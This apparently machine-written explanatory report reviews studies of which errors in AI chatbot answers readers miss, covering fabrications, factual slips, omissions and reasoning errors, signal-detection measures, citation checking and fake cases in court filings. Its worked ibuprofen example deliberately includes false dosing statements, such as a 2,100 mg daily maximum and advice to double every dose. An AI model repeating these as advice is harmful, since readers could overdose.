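# Which kinds of error in AI answers people miss most often

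## What kinds of error do AI answers contain, and how is noticing them measured?

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek write fluent answers that sometimes contain errors. A chatbot may cite a clinical trial that never took place, name the right drug but the wrong dose, leave out an important warning, or reach a conclusion that does not follow from its reasoning. Readers notice some of these errors more often than others. Researchers measure this with methods from psychology, giving people answers with known errors and counting how many they find.

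A chatbot runs on a language model, a program trained on a vast body of text to predict the next word. The model writes an answer one word at a time, predicting each word from the text so far. This is why its errors read as smoothly as its true statements. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that grammar, spelling and politeness follow patterns that recur throughout the training text, so models seldom get them wrong. Birthdays follow no pattern, so if a person's birthday appears only once in the training text, or not at all, the model will still complete "was born on" with a well-formed date, but the date may well be false.

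Kalai and colleagues make this point precise by comparing writing statements with an easier task, sorting statements, half of them true and half false, into valid and invalid. They prove that a model's error rate in writing statements is, roughly, at least twice its error rate in sorting them. Nothing distinguishes true birthdays from false ones, so the model sorts them badly and must also write them badly. In a simplified setting, if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has completed only this first stage of training should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. It will rarely get a country's capital wrong, because capitals appear many times in the text.

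Later training reduces such errors, but the usual way of scoring models works against this. A test that gives a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know" rewards guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, an earlier version of the same work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. None got the title or the year right. One answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", a plausible title for a dissertation in that field, with no clumsy wording to alert a reader.

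### The kinds of error

A *fabrication* is an invented source, quotation, event or finding. A *factual slip* is a small change to a true statement, such as a wrong number, date, name or unit. An *omission* is a missing fact, condition or warning that the reader needs to avoid being misled. A *reasoning error* is a false premise or a step that does not follow in an argument that reads as sound. Some experiments add *contradiction*, where two parts of an answer cannot both be true. Many researchers use "hallucination" for fabrications, but Kalai and colleagues apply it to any plausible falsehood, including a wrong birthday, which is a factual slip under the narrower definitions.

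An ordinary medical question shows the differences. Suppose someone asks how much ibuprofen an adult can take without a prescription, and gets this answer:

> Adults can take one or two 200 mg tablets up to three times a day, at least four hours apart. The maximum dose in 24 hours is 1,200 mg. Ibuprofen may not suit people who have had a stomach ulcer or have a kidney condition.

The doses and the warning agree with the British NHS page *Ibuprofen for adults (Nurofen)*, which puts the daily limit at six 200 mg tablets. The table shows how each kind of error would change the answer. Every altered sentence in it is false or misleading, and the trial is made up.

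| Kind of error | Change to the answer |
|---|---|
| Fabrication | Added: "A 2021 trial in Leeds found that this dose stops nine headaches in ten." |
| Factual slip | "The most to take in 24 hours is 2,100 mg." |
| Omission | The last sentence, on ulcers and kidney conditions, is missing. |
| Reasoning error | Added: "An extra dose is unlikely to cause problems, so it is safe to double every dose." |
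| Contradiction | Added: "Eight tablets a day is within the limit." |

The transposed figure is easier to catch than it looks, because readers can check it against the rest of the answer. Two 200 mg tablets three times a day come to 1,200 mg, which contradicts the 2,100 mg in the next sentence. Readers will notice this if they multiply, but otherwise the figure will look plausible because it is about the right size and in the right place.

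The reasoning error is harder to catch because its first half is true. The NHS page describes an extra dose as unlikely to cause problems, though it advises people to get medical advice if they take too much. But one extra dose on one day is different from doubling every dose, which would mean four tablets three times a day, or 2,400 mg. At that daily dose, the official product text, *Nurofen Pain Relief 200mg Soft Capsules* on emc (the British online compendium of medicines information), notes a possible small rise in the risk of heart attack and stroke. It also warns that the risk of bleeding in the gut grows with the dose. A reader who looked up the premise would find it confirmed, because the error is in the inference that follows the word "so".

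The answer that omits the warning contains no false statement to look up, and a healthy adult could follow it without harm. It misleads only someone with an ulcer or a kidney condition, who may not know that the warning exists. It is also unclear which missing facts should count as omissions. The NHS page also lists asthma, pregnancy, heart and liver conditions, clotting problems and a past stroke among the reasons why ibuprofen may not be suitable, and the "correct" answer above mentions none of them. Researchers who study omissions must therefore decide what a reader needs to know before they can call an answer complete, a decision they don't have to make when they study wrong numbers.

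This report groups fabrications, factual slips, reasoning errors and contradictions as *commission errors*, mainly because they are all present in the text, where a reader could underline them. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) makes much the same distinction between "errors of inclusion" and "errors of omission". In that study, scientists judged AI answers about papers they had written themselves, and the results showed that an answer can contain either kind of error without the other. In one case the system correctly listed the four measurements that a team had made on its microphones, but left out the calibration settings and test conditions. The experts said the list would mislead without them.

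Some errors fall between categories. According to the emc text, studies do not link *low-dose* ibuprofen, up to 1,200 mg a day, with heart attacks or strokes. Without the words about low dose, the sentence would apply to ibuprofen at any dose, which the same document contradicts. The error comes from an omission, but it belongs with the commission errors because it leaves a false sentence that a reader can point to. References can also be hard to classify. Martin-Boyle and colleagues often found citations of real papers with an invented journal name, author or identification number, which could count as fabrications or factual slips. A wrong page number is surely a slip, and a paper with made-up authors is closer to a fabrication, but researchers will not all classify such cases the same way.

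The studies also don't all mean the same thing by "omission". *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studied the written reasoning steps that a model shows with its answer, and defined an omission as a skipped premise or inference. A missing warning about ulcers leaves a gap in what the reader knows about the drug, rather than in an argument, and there is no reason to assume that people notice both kinds of omission equally well.

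### Why asking people does not work

People can report only the errors they noticed, so asking them doesn't reveal which ones they miss. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) reports a qualitative online survey of 192 people, most of them in Germany and Switzerland, about their experience with ChatGPT. Of the 187 who used large language models (LLMs), 68% said they had encountered hallucinations, 18% said they had not, and 14% were unsure. One of the unsure wrote, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected". The 18% may have encountered no errors or missed them all, and the 68% could report only the errors they caught.

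The way people check answers also skews which errors they report. Among those who had met hallucinations, 58% said they recognized them by poor content, and one respondent checked answers only "if the answers seem wrong or unclear to me". People who check this way will miss errors that seem right. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chatbot produces ten fabrications and ten omissions, and a reader notices eight of the fabrications and one of the omissions. Asked about it later, that reader will honestly say that the chatbot's problem is making things up, even though it left things out just as often.

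People's reports of their own checking are also unreliable. In the survey, 38% said they always verified AI answers, yet Ryser and colleagues found that some people who claimed this also admitted to relying on AI summaries without question. The survey shows how people decide what to check, but it cannot provide a miss rate because nobody knows how many errors were in the answers respondents saw.

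### Planted errors

Researchers measure whether people notice errors by inserting the errors themselves. They start with an answer they have checked, change one thing, confirm that the change is the only fault, and show the result to readers. Since they know what is wrong and where, they can count the readers who miss it. The method is older than chatbots. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes an experiment in which a journal added nine major errors to reports of medical trials and asked 607 peer reviewers to take part. The reviewers found 2.6 errors on average.

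Most of the work is making sure that the clean text has no errors and the flawed text has only the intended one. Park and colleagues began with 400 moral scenarios, each a picture with a short text, and had a model write a verdict on each with its reasoning steps. A second model screened the reasoning for errors, and two people then checked it. The team then made flawed copies of these clean versions, each with a single omission, contradiction or hallucination. Two annotators confirmed the intended error in 95.8% of cases and found an unintended second one in 3.3%, most often a borderline omission left by an edit meant to create a contradiction. Each of 800 online workers then saw one item and answered the question "Does the reasoning contain a factual or logical error?"

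A yes to that question doesn't prove that the reader noticed the planted error, because they may have objected to something else or simply disliked the verdict. The wording could also make readers more likely to report some kinds of error than others. For example, they might hesitate to call a missing step a "factual or logical error", but would not hesitate over a contradiction. Experiments that make readers mark the faulty passage avoid the first problem, but they have trouble with omissions because there is no passage to mark.

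Another weakness of planted errors is that someone has to choose them. Many readers would notice a daily maximum of 12,000 mg, and probably hardly any would notice one of 1,300 mg, although both are factual slips in the same sentence. If an experiment shows that readers catch more fabrications than slips, the result applies to other errors only to the extent that the planted ones were typical. Martin-Boyle and colleagues avoided this problem by using errors that their system had made unaided. Their readers knew the source papers because they had written them. However, nobody had a full list of the errors in advance, so the study can show which kinds the experts tended to overlook but cannot give a strict miss rate.

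The results also depend on whether readers know to look for errors, as they do in *prompted reading*. In *unprompted reading*, they have some other purpose, such as making a decision or writing a summary, and the researchers watch whether they react to the error. Unprompted reading is closer to ordinary use but harder to score, since a reader who says nothing may have missed the error, or noticed it and thought it unimportant.

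Noticing can also be partly prompted. Martin-Boyle and colleagues had ten scientists read the answers and comment freely on their shortcomings, then go through them again with a list of questions about particular kinds of error. On the first pass the scientists had no list, but they knew they were there to judge. The list still changed what they found, and invented citation details in particular came up mostly on the second pass. The study by Park and colleagues is better read as prompted, because its yes/no question about errors hints that there may be one, although they regard the question as a measure of spontaneous scrutiny.

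### Detection, false alarms and sensitivity

The simplest result of such an experiment is the *detection rate*, the share of flawed answers that readers flag as flawed. The share they don't flag is the miss rate. These rates alone are not enough to tell whether readers can distinguish flawed answers from correct ones, because a reader who flagged every answer without looking at it would have a detection rate of 100%. A careful experiment therefore mixes in correct answers and records the *false-alarm rate*, the share of those that readers wrongly flag. This makes noticing errors in AI output a signal detection task, psychologists' term for picking out a signal against a noisy background. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes the job of people who monitor AI systems this way.

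Psychologists combine the two rates into one measure of *sensitivity*, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime":

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Fifty per cent becomes 0, higher percentages become positive numbers and lower ones negative. A reader who flags flawed and correct answers equally often has a d′ of 0, however many errors they catch.

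One hypothetical group of readers flags 70% of flawed answers and 40% of correct ones. A second flags 50% of flawed answers and 5% of correct ones. The second group detects fewer flawed answers but is much better at telling them from correct ones. Its d′ is 0 − (−1.64), or about 1.64, compared with 0.524 − (−0.253), or about 0.78, for the first group.

Out of 100 answers of which ten are flawed, the first group would flag seven flawed answers and 36 good ones, so only about one flag in six would be correct. The second group would flag five flawed answers and four or five good ones. The first group might still be preferable where a missed error could kill someone and a second look takes little effort, since it misses three flawed answers and the second group misses five. But it misses fewer only because it flags more readily. If the second group flagged readily enough to raise its false-alarm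 rate to 40%, the same d′ would give it a detection rate of about 92%.

Psychologists measure this readiness to flag with the *criterion*, which they calculate separately from d′. *The differential effect of chronological age and brain age on cognitive fatigue*, an example from outside AI research, calculates it as minus half the sum of the two z values, so a higher figure means a more cautious reader. Telling people to look for errors may sharpen their attention, which raises d′, or only make them suspicious of everything, which lowers the criterion and leaves d′ unchanged. Either could raise the detection rate, so that rate alone cannot show which happened.

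Park and colleagues compared three kinds of error against the same error-free reasoning, which readers flagged 15.5% of the time. Because all three kinds share this false-alarm rate, d′ ranks them in the same order as their detection rates. Comparisons between experiments need d′, because readers in one experiment may have been far more willing to call something wrong than readers in another.

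## Which kinds are missed most when several are tested side by side?

In an experiment with 800 readers, people missed omissions far more often than fabrications or contradictions. In another, 20 physicians missed omissions about as often as factual slips. The two results are hard to compare directly because the teams compared omissions with different kinds of error and their readers were doing different tasks.

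### Flawed reasoning about moral questions

Park and colleagues ran the larger experiment, in which online workers in the United States judged a model's reasoning about moral scenarios. To make the flawed versions, the team first had a model score each sentence of the error-free reasoning by how much the verdict depended on it. They made omissions by deleting an important sentence and editing the surrounding text so it still read smoothly. They made contradictions by rewriting an important sentence to negate its main claim, so that it conflicted with the steps around it. For fabrications, they added a plausible detail that neither the picture nor the description supported.

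An invented example shows what the readers were up against. Suppose the picture shows a man pocketing a wallet from a bench while a woman walks away, and the reasoning runs:

> The wallet belongs to the woman who is walking away. The man puts it in his pocket without calling after her. Keeping what belongs to someone else is wrong. So the man is acting wrongly.

Deleting the third sentence creates an omission. Changing it to "Keeping what belongs to someone else is not wrong" creates a contradiction, because the conclusion no longer fits. Adding that a child is watching the man, when the picture shows no child, creates a fabrication.

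The table gives the main results. The brackets hold 95% confidence intervals, and the first row gives the false-alarm rate.

| Reasoning | Readers who flagged an error | d′ | Agreement with the verdict (1–7) | Trust in the system (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-free | 15.5% (9.6–19.8) | – | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% (32.6–46.6) | 0.75 | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Fabrication | 66.3% (59.5–72.6) | 1.44 | 3.38 | 2.22 |
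| Contradiction | 69.0% (62.6–75.4) | 1.51 | 3.52 | 2.33 |

Readers missed 61% of the omissions, compared with 34% of the fabrications and 31% of the contradictions. Their sensitivity to omissions, measured by d′, was about half their sensitivity to either of the other kinds. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, since a gap of 13 points separates the interval for omissions from the nearest other interval. The intervals for fabrications and contradictions overlap almost completely, so the experiment doesn't show that readers miss one more often than the other.

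Half of the verdicts matched the scenario collection's label, and half went against it. The order of the kinds was the same in both halves, but readers flagged everything more often when the verdict was wrong. Detection rose from 31% to 48% for omissions, from 51% to 78% for fabrications and from 55% to 82% for contradictions. But false alarms also rose, from 4% to 27%, so sensitivity (d′) fell from about 1.3 to 0.6 for omissions, from 1.8 to 1.4 for fabrications and from 1.9 to 1.5 for contradictions. Readers who disliked a verdict were apparently readier to say that the reasoning contained an error, whether or not it did. The d′ values for correct verdicts are rough, because the 4% false-alarm rate represents only four of about 100 readers.

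### Agreement, trust and confident wording

Readers who flagged an error in flawed reasoning gave average ratings of 3.30 for agreement and 1.99 for trust. Those who flagged nothing averaged 4.08 and 3.12, close to the ratings for error-free reasoning. Agreement and trust were strongly correlated (0.82), and both tended to be lower where detection was higher, with correlations of −0.29 for agreement and −0.45 for trust.

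Park and colleagues take this as a sign that people who agree with a verdict are less likely to examine its reasoning, though they concede that their data do not show that agreement causes inattention. Reporting an error could easily have lowered agreement and trust instead, because every worker answered the question about errors before rating either. Someone who has just reported an error has an obvious reason to trust the system less.

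The team also counted the cases in which a reader missed the error and then gave a rating of 5 or more for agreement or trust. This happened with 27.5% of omissions, 14.5% of contradictions and 13.0% of fabrications. The figure for omissions is probably higher because readers missed more of them, not because a missed omission is especially persuasive. Dividing each figure by the miss rate for that kind of error shows that 45% of readers who missed an omission gave such a rating, compared with 47% for contradictions and 39% for fabrications.

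An appendix to the same paper gives different figures for what seems to be the same measure. It puts omissions at 42% when the verdict was correct and 35% when it was incorrect, which cannot average to 27.5%. If the appendix is right, missed omissions were both more common and more persuasive than the other kinds. By either set of figures, missed omissions led to misplaced reliance at least roughly twice as often as the other errors.

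Readers also missed more errors when the reasoning sounded confident. Park and colleagues gave each piece of reasoning a hedged tone (using words such as "might" and "perhaps"), a neutral tone or a confident tone ("definitely" or "without doubt"). Readers flagged an error 50.4% of the time when the wording was hedged, 47.0% when it was neutral and 40.5% when it was confident. The effect was largest for omissions. Agreement and trust hardly changed.

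Park and colleagues conclude that confident wording suppresses scrutiny. They describe the detection rates for the three tones as averages over the three kinds of error, but the tone rates average 46%, while the rates for the kinds of error average 58%. Including error-free reasoning lowers the second average to 48%, which is much closer. If the tone rates do include error-free reasoning, confident wording may have made people less willing to flag anything, without making them worse at telling flawed reasoning from sound. To settle this, we would need to know how often people flagged error-free reasoning in each tone.

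### Were some of the omissions really errors?

The main objection to the 39.4% figure is that some of the missing steps may have been too obvious to need stating. In the wallet example, almost every reader would fill in the sentence about keeping other people's property. A reader might notice that it was missing and still answer no, because people leave out such premises all the time. That reader would count as having missed an error.

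Park and colleagues raise this objection themselves, and their checks give it some support. The two annotators who checked the error-free reasoning agreed on 96.6% of it, but most of their disagreements were about whether a step was missing. The team later repeated its analysis without the borderline omissions, and omissions were still among the strongest predictors of misplaced trust. This addresses the doubtful cases, but it doesn't distinguish readers who overlooked a gap from those who saw it and didn't mind.

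The wording of the question probably contributed too, since it may have discouraged readers from reporting gaps. AI models given the same question also flagged few omissions, but flagged many more once the instructions defined what an omission was. People may therefore have missed more omissions partly because they were less willing to call them errors. But d′ for omissions would have to double to match the other kinds, and wording seems unlikely to explain all of that difference.

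The objection is much weaker for missing facts and warnings, such as the one about ibuprofen and ulcers, because readers cannot supply those from common sense. People might notice such omissions less often than they noticed the missing steps in this experiment.

### Physicians editing AI-drafted messages

Biro and colleagues tested readers on a task much closer to their ordinary work: answering portal messages, the questions that patients send to a medical practice online. Their study appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area went through 18 patient messages, each with a reply drafted by AI, and edited the replies as they wished before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained errors.

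Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the four errors. One draft had a typo in a medication's name. One gave outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination. One missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The last answered a message about a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, with generic advice about stomach viruses.

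The typo and the outdated guidance are factual slips, since each gives a wrong detail. The blood-clot draft is an omission, because it didn't tell the patient that the symptoms were urgent. The ketoacidosis draft is harder to classify. Medical Economics calls it an omission, and the crucial warning is missing, but the draft also treats the illness as a stomach bug, which is a mistake a reader could point to in the text.

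According to epocrates, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians (65% to 75%) failed to deal adequately with each of the four errors. Only one physician corrected all four drafts. Seven to nine (35% to 45%) sent each flawed draft unchanged. By subtraction, another four to eight edited each one but left the error in or only partly fixed it. Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

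PcMED Project and Medical Economics do not report how many sound drafts physicians wrongly changed. Without this false-alarm rate, d′ cannot be calculated and compared with the values from the larger experiment.

### Did the physicians miss both kinds equally?

In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) found that AI models checking clinical notes were much worse at noticing omissions than false additions. For a human comparison, they cite Biro and colleagues' study and report that the physicians in it caught omissions and objective errors at roughly the same rate, about a quarter to a third of each. They infer that human reviewers miss omissions "but not selectively", though they call the comparison indicative only.

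The published figures fit the first part of that reading. Medical Economics reports that five of the 20 physicians caught the ketoacidosis error, so 15 missed it. The average physician missed 66.6% of the four flawed drafts, or about 53 misses out of a possible 80. At least 13 physicians missed each draft, so the other three drafts must have had about 13 misses each. This means that 25% of the physicians caught the ketoacidosis error, which was an omission, and about 35% caught the other omission and each of the two slips.

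This is much weaker evidence about human reviewers in general. The 20 physicians each read two drafts with an omission and two with a slip, so they had 40 chances to catch each kind of error. With so few chances, luck alone could shift the difference between the two catch rates by about 20 percentage points in either direction. The observed difference is about 5 points, so the true difference could be zero, or it could be nearly as large as the 27 points between omissions and fabrications in the experiment by Park and colleagues.

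More physicians would not have solved the problem, because there would still be only two examples of each kind. With a more glaring typo or a subtler emergency, the result could have been quite different. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, has the same weakness. Three of its five tasks contained one planted error each, all of different types, so nobody can separate the effect of the error type from the effect of the task. The paper lists this as a limitation.

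### Why the two experiments differ

The table compares the designs.

| | Park and colleagues | Biro and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | 800 online workers | 20 primary care physicians |
| Texts per reader | One | 18, of which four were flawed |
| Task | Say whether the reasoning contains an error | Edit a reply and send it |
| What counted as a catch | Answering yes | Correcting the error |
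| Flawed texts of each kind | About 200 | Two |
| Kinds compared | Omissions, fabrications, contradictions | Omissions, factual slips |

The last row probably matters most. Park and colleagues did not test factual slips, and the errors in the physicians' drafts included no invented sources or contradictions between two sentences. Both results could be right if omissions and factual slips are about equally hard to notice, and invented sources and contradictions are easier to notice than either.

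The readers also had different material to check against. In the moral scenarios, a worker could compare a fabrication with the picture and a contradiction with the sentence before it, but nothing on the page showed where a step had been deleted. The physicians, by contrast, could spot omissions by reading the patients' messages closely, because the messages described signs of a blood clot and of ketoacidosis that the drafts had failed to address. But they had to know the current guidance to catch the outdated vaccine advice, and a typo in a long drug name is easy to miss.

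The task may have hidden a difference between the kinds of error, because physicians who send a draft without really reading it miss every kind, which brings the miss rates closer together. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of the physicians skim and catch nothing, while the other half read carefully and catch 70% of slips and 50% of omissions. The whole group would then catch 35% of slips and 25% of omissions, so the difference would shrink from 20 points to 10. The share of drafts sent unedited suggests that this could have happened, although some physicians may have read a draft carefully and found nothing to change.

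Both experiments also count an error as missed if the reader noticed it but thought it unimportant. In the moral scenarios, this probably makes omissions look harder to notice than they are. Among the physicians, it is more likely to affect the typo than the two emergencies, since a physician might decide that the patient would understand the misspelled name.

The physicians caught fewer of the omissions in their task than the online workers caught in theirs, even though expertise might have helped the physicians notice what was missing from a reply to a worried parent. This is weak evidence about the relative skill of the two groups, because the workers were asked directly about errors while the physicians were busy answering messages. Most of the drafts were also sound, and Medical Economics quotes the research team as suggesting that this may have made the physicians less vigilant.

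### Two further comparisons

In a small trial reported in *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) had three clinicians compare AI summaries with the medical records or consultation transcripts behind them. The clinicians highlighted anything important that the summary had left out, then edited the summary. This task should have made omissions easier to catch. In the 38 reviews they did without AI assistance, they highlighted 50.4% of the omissions and removed or rewrote 47% of the sentences that the source did not support.

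So omissions were no harder to catch than fabrications when readers were looking for them and had the source in front of them. This evidence is limited, though. All three clinicians were co-authors of the study, and their individual rates for omissions were 70%, 63% and 20%, so the average describes none of them well. They also highlighted very freely, marking about 33 sentences per review, of which only 15% matched an omission on the answer key. The two rates also measure different actions, because clinicians highlighted omissions but edited unsupported sentences. One clinician rewrote most of the summaries from scratch, and would have changed many unsupported sentences without noticing they were unsupported.

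The errors in this trial were not planted but made by the summarizing model itself, and a second model, GPT-5, compiled the answer key. In one example from the documents that Bedi and colleagues used, a man with heart failure visits his doctor. The errors listed in the key include omitting that he has no vision problems after cataract surgery and adding an unsupported instruction to monitor his blood pressure and report any changes, which sounds like something any doctor would say. Readers could reasonably leave either one unflagged, which may partly explain why the rates are so similar.

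The other comparison is a proofreading study of reports written by people. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, gave 12 radiologists in China 100 emergency reports containing 64 planted errors. Senior radiologists and attending radiologists, who are fully qualified specialists, found between 68.8% and 93.8% of the errors. For the residents, who are still in training, Shen and colleagues report overall rates of 51.6% and 53.1%. The residents found 25% and 50% of the critical omissions. Both rates were 33% for a mixed group of "other errors", which included wrong dates, wrong units and misnumbered images.

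These results are closer to those of Biro and colleagues, in that omissions and small factual slips were about equally hard to catch. The residents must also have done better on the remaining errors to reach overall rates above 50%. Those errors included wrong words, misspellings and confusions of left and right. Confusing left and right can make a report contradict itself, as when it describes a fragment beside the left finger and then concludes that it is beside the right one.

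The omissions in these reports were unusual, however. Typically, the radiologist had described a finding in the body of the report but left it out of the conclusion. In one example, the body describes thickened sinus linings and the conclusion reads "Normal study". A proofreader can catch this as they would a contradiction, by comparing two parts of the same report. The category also included dropped words, as when "no fracture" becomes "fracture". That leaves a false statement on the page, so it would count here as a commission error.

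### The ranking that survives

The best-supported finding is that readers miss omissions more often than they miss fabrications or contradictions. There is no good evidence that they miss fabrications and contradictions at different rates. This ranking rests almost entirely on an experiment by Park and colleagues, which had many examples of each kind and measured the false-alarm rate. It applies most directly to ordinary readers judging a short argument, where the omission is a missing step and the fabrication is something they can check against a picture. The trial by Bedi and colleagues suggests that the difference may shrink or disappear when people search for omissions with the source beside them, but it had only three readers, which is too few to establish that.

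Where factual slips rank is less certain. In small samples, physicians and radiology residents both missed them about as often as omissions. Even combined with the larger experiment, these results don't show that people miss slips more often than fabrications, because there is little reason to think the omissions in the different studies were equally hard to notice. One was a missing moral premise, and another was a missed emergency.

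Neither main experiment covered all four kinds. Reasoning errors are the largest gap, because no one in these studies planted a step that sounds valid but isn't. The contradictions in the moral scenarios come closest, but readers can find a contradiction by comparing two sentences, while a bad inference can occur in an argument whose sentences are all consistent with each other. The ketoacidosis draft arguably contained a bad inference, since it went from a child's symptoms to the wrong illness, and three-quarters of the physicians left it in.

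## How often do invented facts and sources get past readers?

Someone reading an ordinary AI answer usually has only their own knowledge to compare it with, so they can notice an invention only if it contradicts something they know. An invented paper with a plausible title and a real author doesn't contradict anything they know, so readers can catch it only by looking it up, which they seldom do. Many people expect fabrications to be the easiest errors to spot, and the experiment by Park and colleagues seems to support them, since readers caught far more fabrications than omissions. But those readers could check each fabrication against a picture.

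### Inventions that clash and inventions that look ordinary

Some invented sources are obvious only to readers with inside knowledge. In June 2026 the technology blog Techdirt reported that a website called News-USA Today had quoted five nonexistent experts from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, in two months. They had names such as Sarah Chen and Emma Rodriguez. The foundation's staff could spot the fakes immediately because they know their colleagues, but other readers had no reason to doubt an ordinary name attached to a real organization.

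Invented technical details can also get past readers. When Martin-Boyle and colleagues asked their system about "BVI noise", it expanded the initials as "Boundary Value Problem". They actually stand for "blade vortex interaction", as an acoustics specialist would know. A layperson might notice that the last letter doesn't fit, but could also accept the answer because "boundary value problem" is a real mathematical term and sounds right in a technical answer.

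Invented references are harder still to spot, because even a specialist has not heard of every paper in the field. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), an audit of 69,557 citations produced by ten models, found slight differences between invented and real references. The invented ones tended to list fewer authors, 1.81 on average. Given one invented and one real reference, a program trained on such features would rate the invented one as more suspicious about 88% of the time. A short author list is little help to a human reader, though, since plenty of real papers have one or two authors.

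### Scientists reading about their own papers

Martin-Boyle and colleagues studied readers who knew the subject as well as anyone could. The team first drew up a list of 20 error patterns from 68 questions and answers about papers by two scientists on the team. It then recruited ten other scientists and engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center, with 10 to 45 years of research experience. Each chose three of their own papers and wrote twelve questions about them, which an AI system answered from the text of the papers.

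In two-hour sessions, the experts first commented freely on the answers, then went through them again with 34 questions based on the list. For some of the main kinds of error, the table shows how many of the ten experts named each one in each part.

| Kind of error | Without the list | With the list |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpretation of the paper | 10 | 0 |
| Right idea, wrong details | 8 | 2 |
| Missing the main point | 8 | 1 |
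| Invented technical content | 3 | not on the list |
| Invented numerical data | 1 | 0 |
| Invented page, section, table or figure numbers | 1 | 2 |
| Invented citation details | 1 | 8 |

The second column of figures seems to count only new finds, since all ten experts named misinterpretations in the first part and none did in the second. For most kinds of error the list added little. Invented citation details are the exception. Eight experts named them with the list, and at least seven of those eight had said nothing about them the first time. (The paper's text identifies only five of the eight, but even five would be a large increase.)

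All ten experts checked the answers against their papers and were strict about numbers, equations and figures, but only one set out to check whether the citations were correct. Martin-Boyle and colleagues describe the other discoveries of citation errors as incidental, as when one expert noticed a mistake in their own name. They suggest that the experts lacked time in a two-hour session to check bibliographic details and did not know that models invent citations.

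The low figures for the other inventions are less informative, because nobody knows how many answers contained them. The study also has no false-alarm rate. Its system ran on Mixtral 8x7B, a small model that is now several years old, so it probably invented more than a current chatbot would. That affects how many inventions there were to find, but it does not explain why experts who checked equations did not check the references.

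### Do readers open the sources?

People rarely open the sources that AI answers cite. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analyzed the web browsing of 900 US adults during March 2025. When a results page included an AI Overview, Google's AI-written summary, people clicked on one of its cited sources in about 1% of visits. The team could match clicks only to the first three sources, and it retrieved the summaries in April, so some people may have seen a different version. Neither problem is likely to hide many clicks. Many of these people probably wanted a quick answer and weren't trying to check it.

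People check references more when asked to judge accuracy, but they still check few of them. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to evaluate the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems, without mentioning the references. Students checked ChatGPT's references most, hovering over about 22% and clicking on about 12%. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even for systems with poor references.

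In a larger experiment, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate how much they trusted the answers. Some answers had no citations, and others had one or five. Each citation was a number that showed a web address when people held the mouse over it. People checked citations in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, or just under 10%. More than half of the people who saw citations never checked any.

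Ding and colleagues replaced some participants' citations with random ones taken from other people's questions. People trusted answers with random citations more than answers with none, but less than answers with relevant citations. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed AI search answers to 4,927 US adults and varied whether the links were valid or were broken, invalid or invented. Links again raised trust, but in this study bad links raised it as much as valid ones.

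The two results may differ because readers can spot a random citation about an unrelated subject as soon as they see the address, whereas an invented link can look appropriate. Neither experiment measured how often people noticed the bad citations, because participants rated their trust and did not report errors. Someone could notice a broken link and still trust the answer, particularly since Li and Aral left the answer unchanged. But if many people had noticed the bad links, trust should have fallen at least a little.

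Researchers also check references less than they think. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarizes a survey in which 87% said they always verify AI-generated citations, but 42% said they copied reference entries without checking them, and 77% of peer reviewers did not check references thoroughly.

### Invented cases in court filings

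Lawyers have stronger reasons to check than most readers, because a court may punish them for citing a case that does not exist. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about material that AI invented, most of it fake citations. The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* put the count at 129 around May 2025. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reports that it had reached 2,334 by 23 November 2026. Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, according to Hicks (2026) in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, but professionals make the same mistake.

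One well-documented example is *R (LYC) v Director of Public Prosecutions*, which the High Court in London decided on 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026) sets out the sequence of events:

- On 21 April, a senior prosecutor at the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) decided to continue prosecuting a boy over something he had allegedly done at the age of 11. Her written record referred three times to a case called *R v J* [2024] EWCA Crim 3529, which does not exist.
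- On 27 April, the Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed the decision.
- On 7 October, the CPS sent the record to the boy's lawyers, who found the citation.

The invented case therefore stayed in the record for more than five months, during which a senior colleague confirmed it, until the opposing side caught it. The judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory" but ruled that the error did not affect the outcome. *The Guardian* understands that the citation came from an AI response to an internet search, though the court did not make that finding. According to *Прецедент, якого не існує* (2026), in the Ukrainian legal newspaper Закон і Бізнес, the prosecutor said she had meant a real decision from 15 years earlier.

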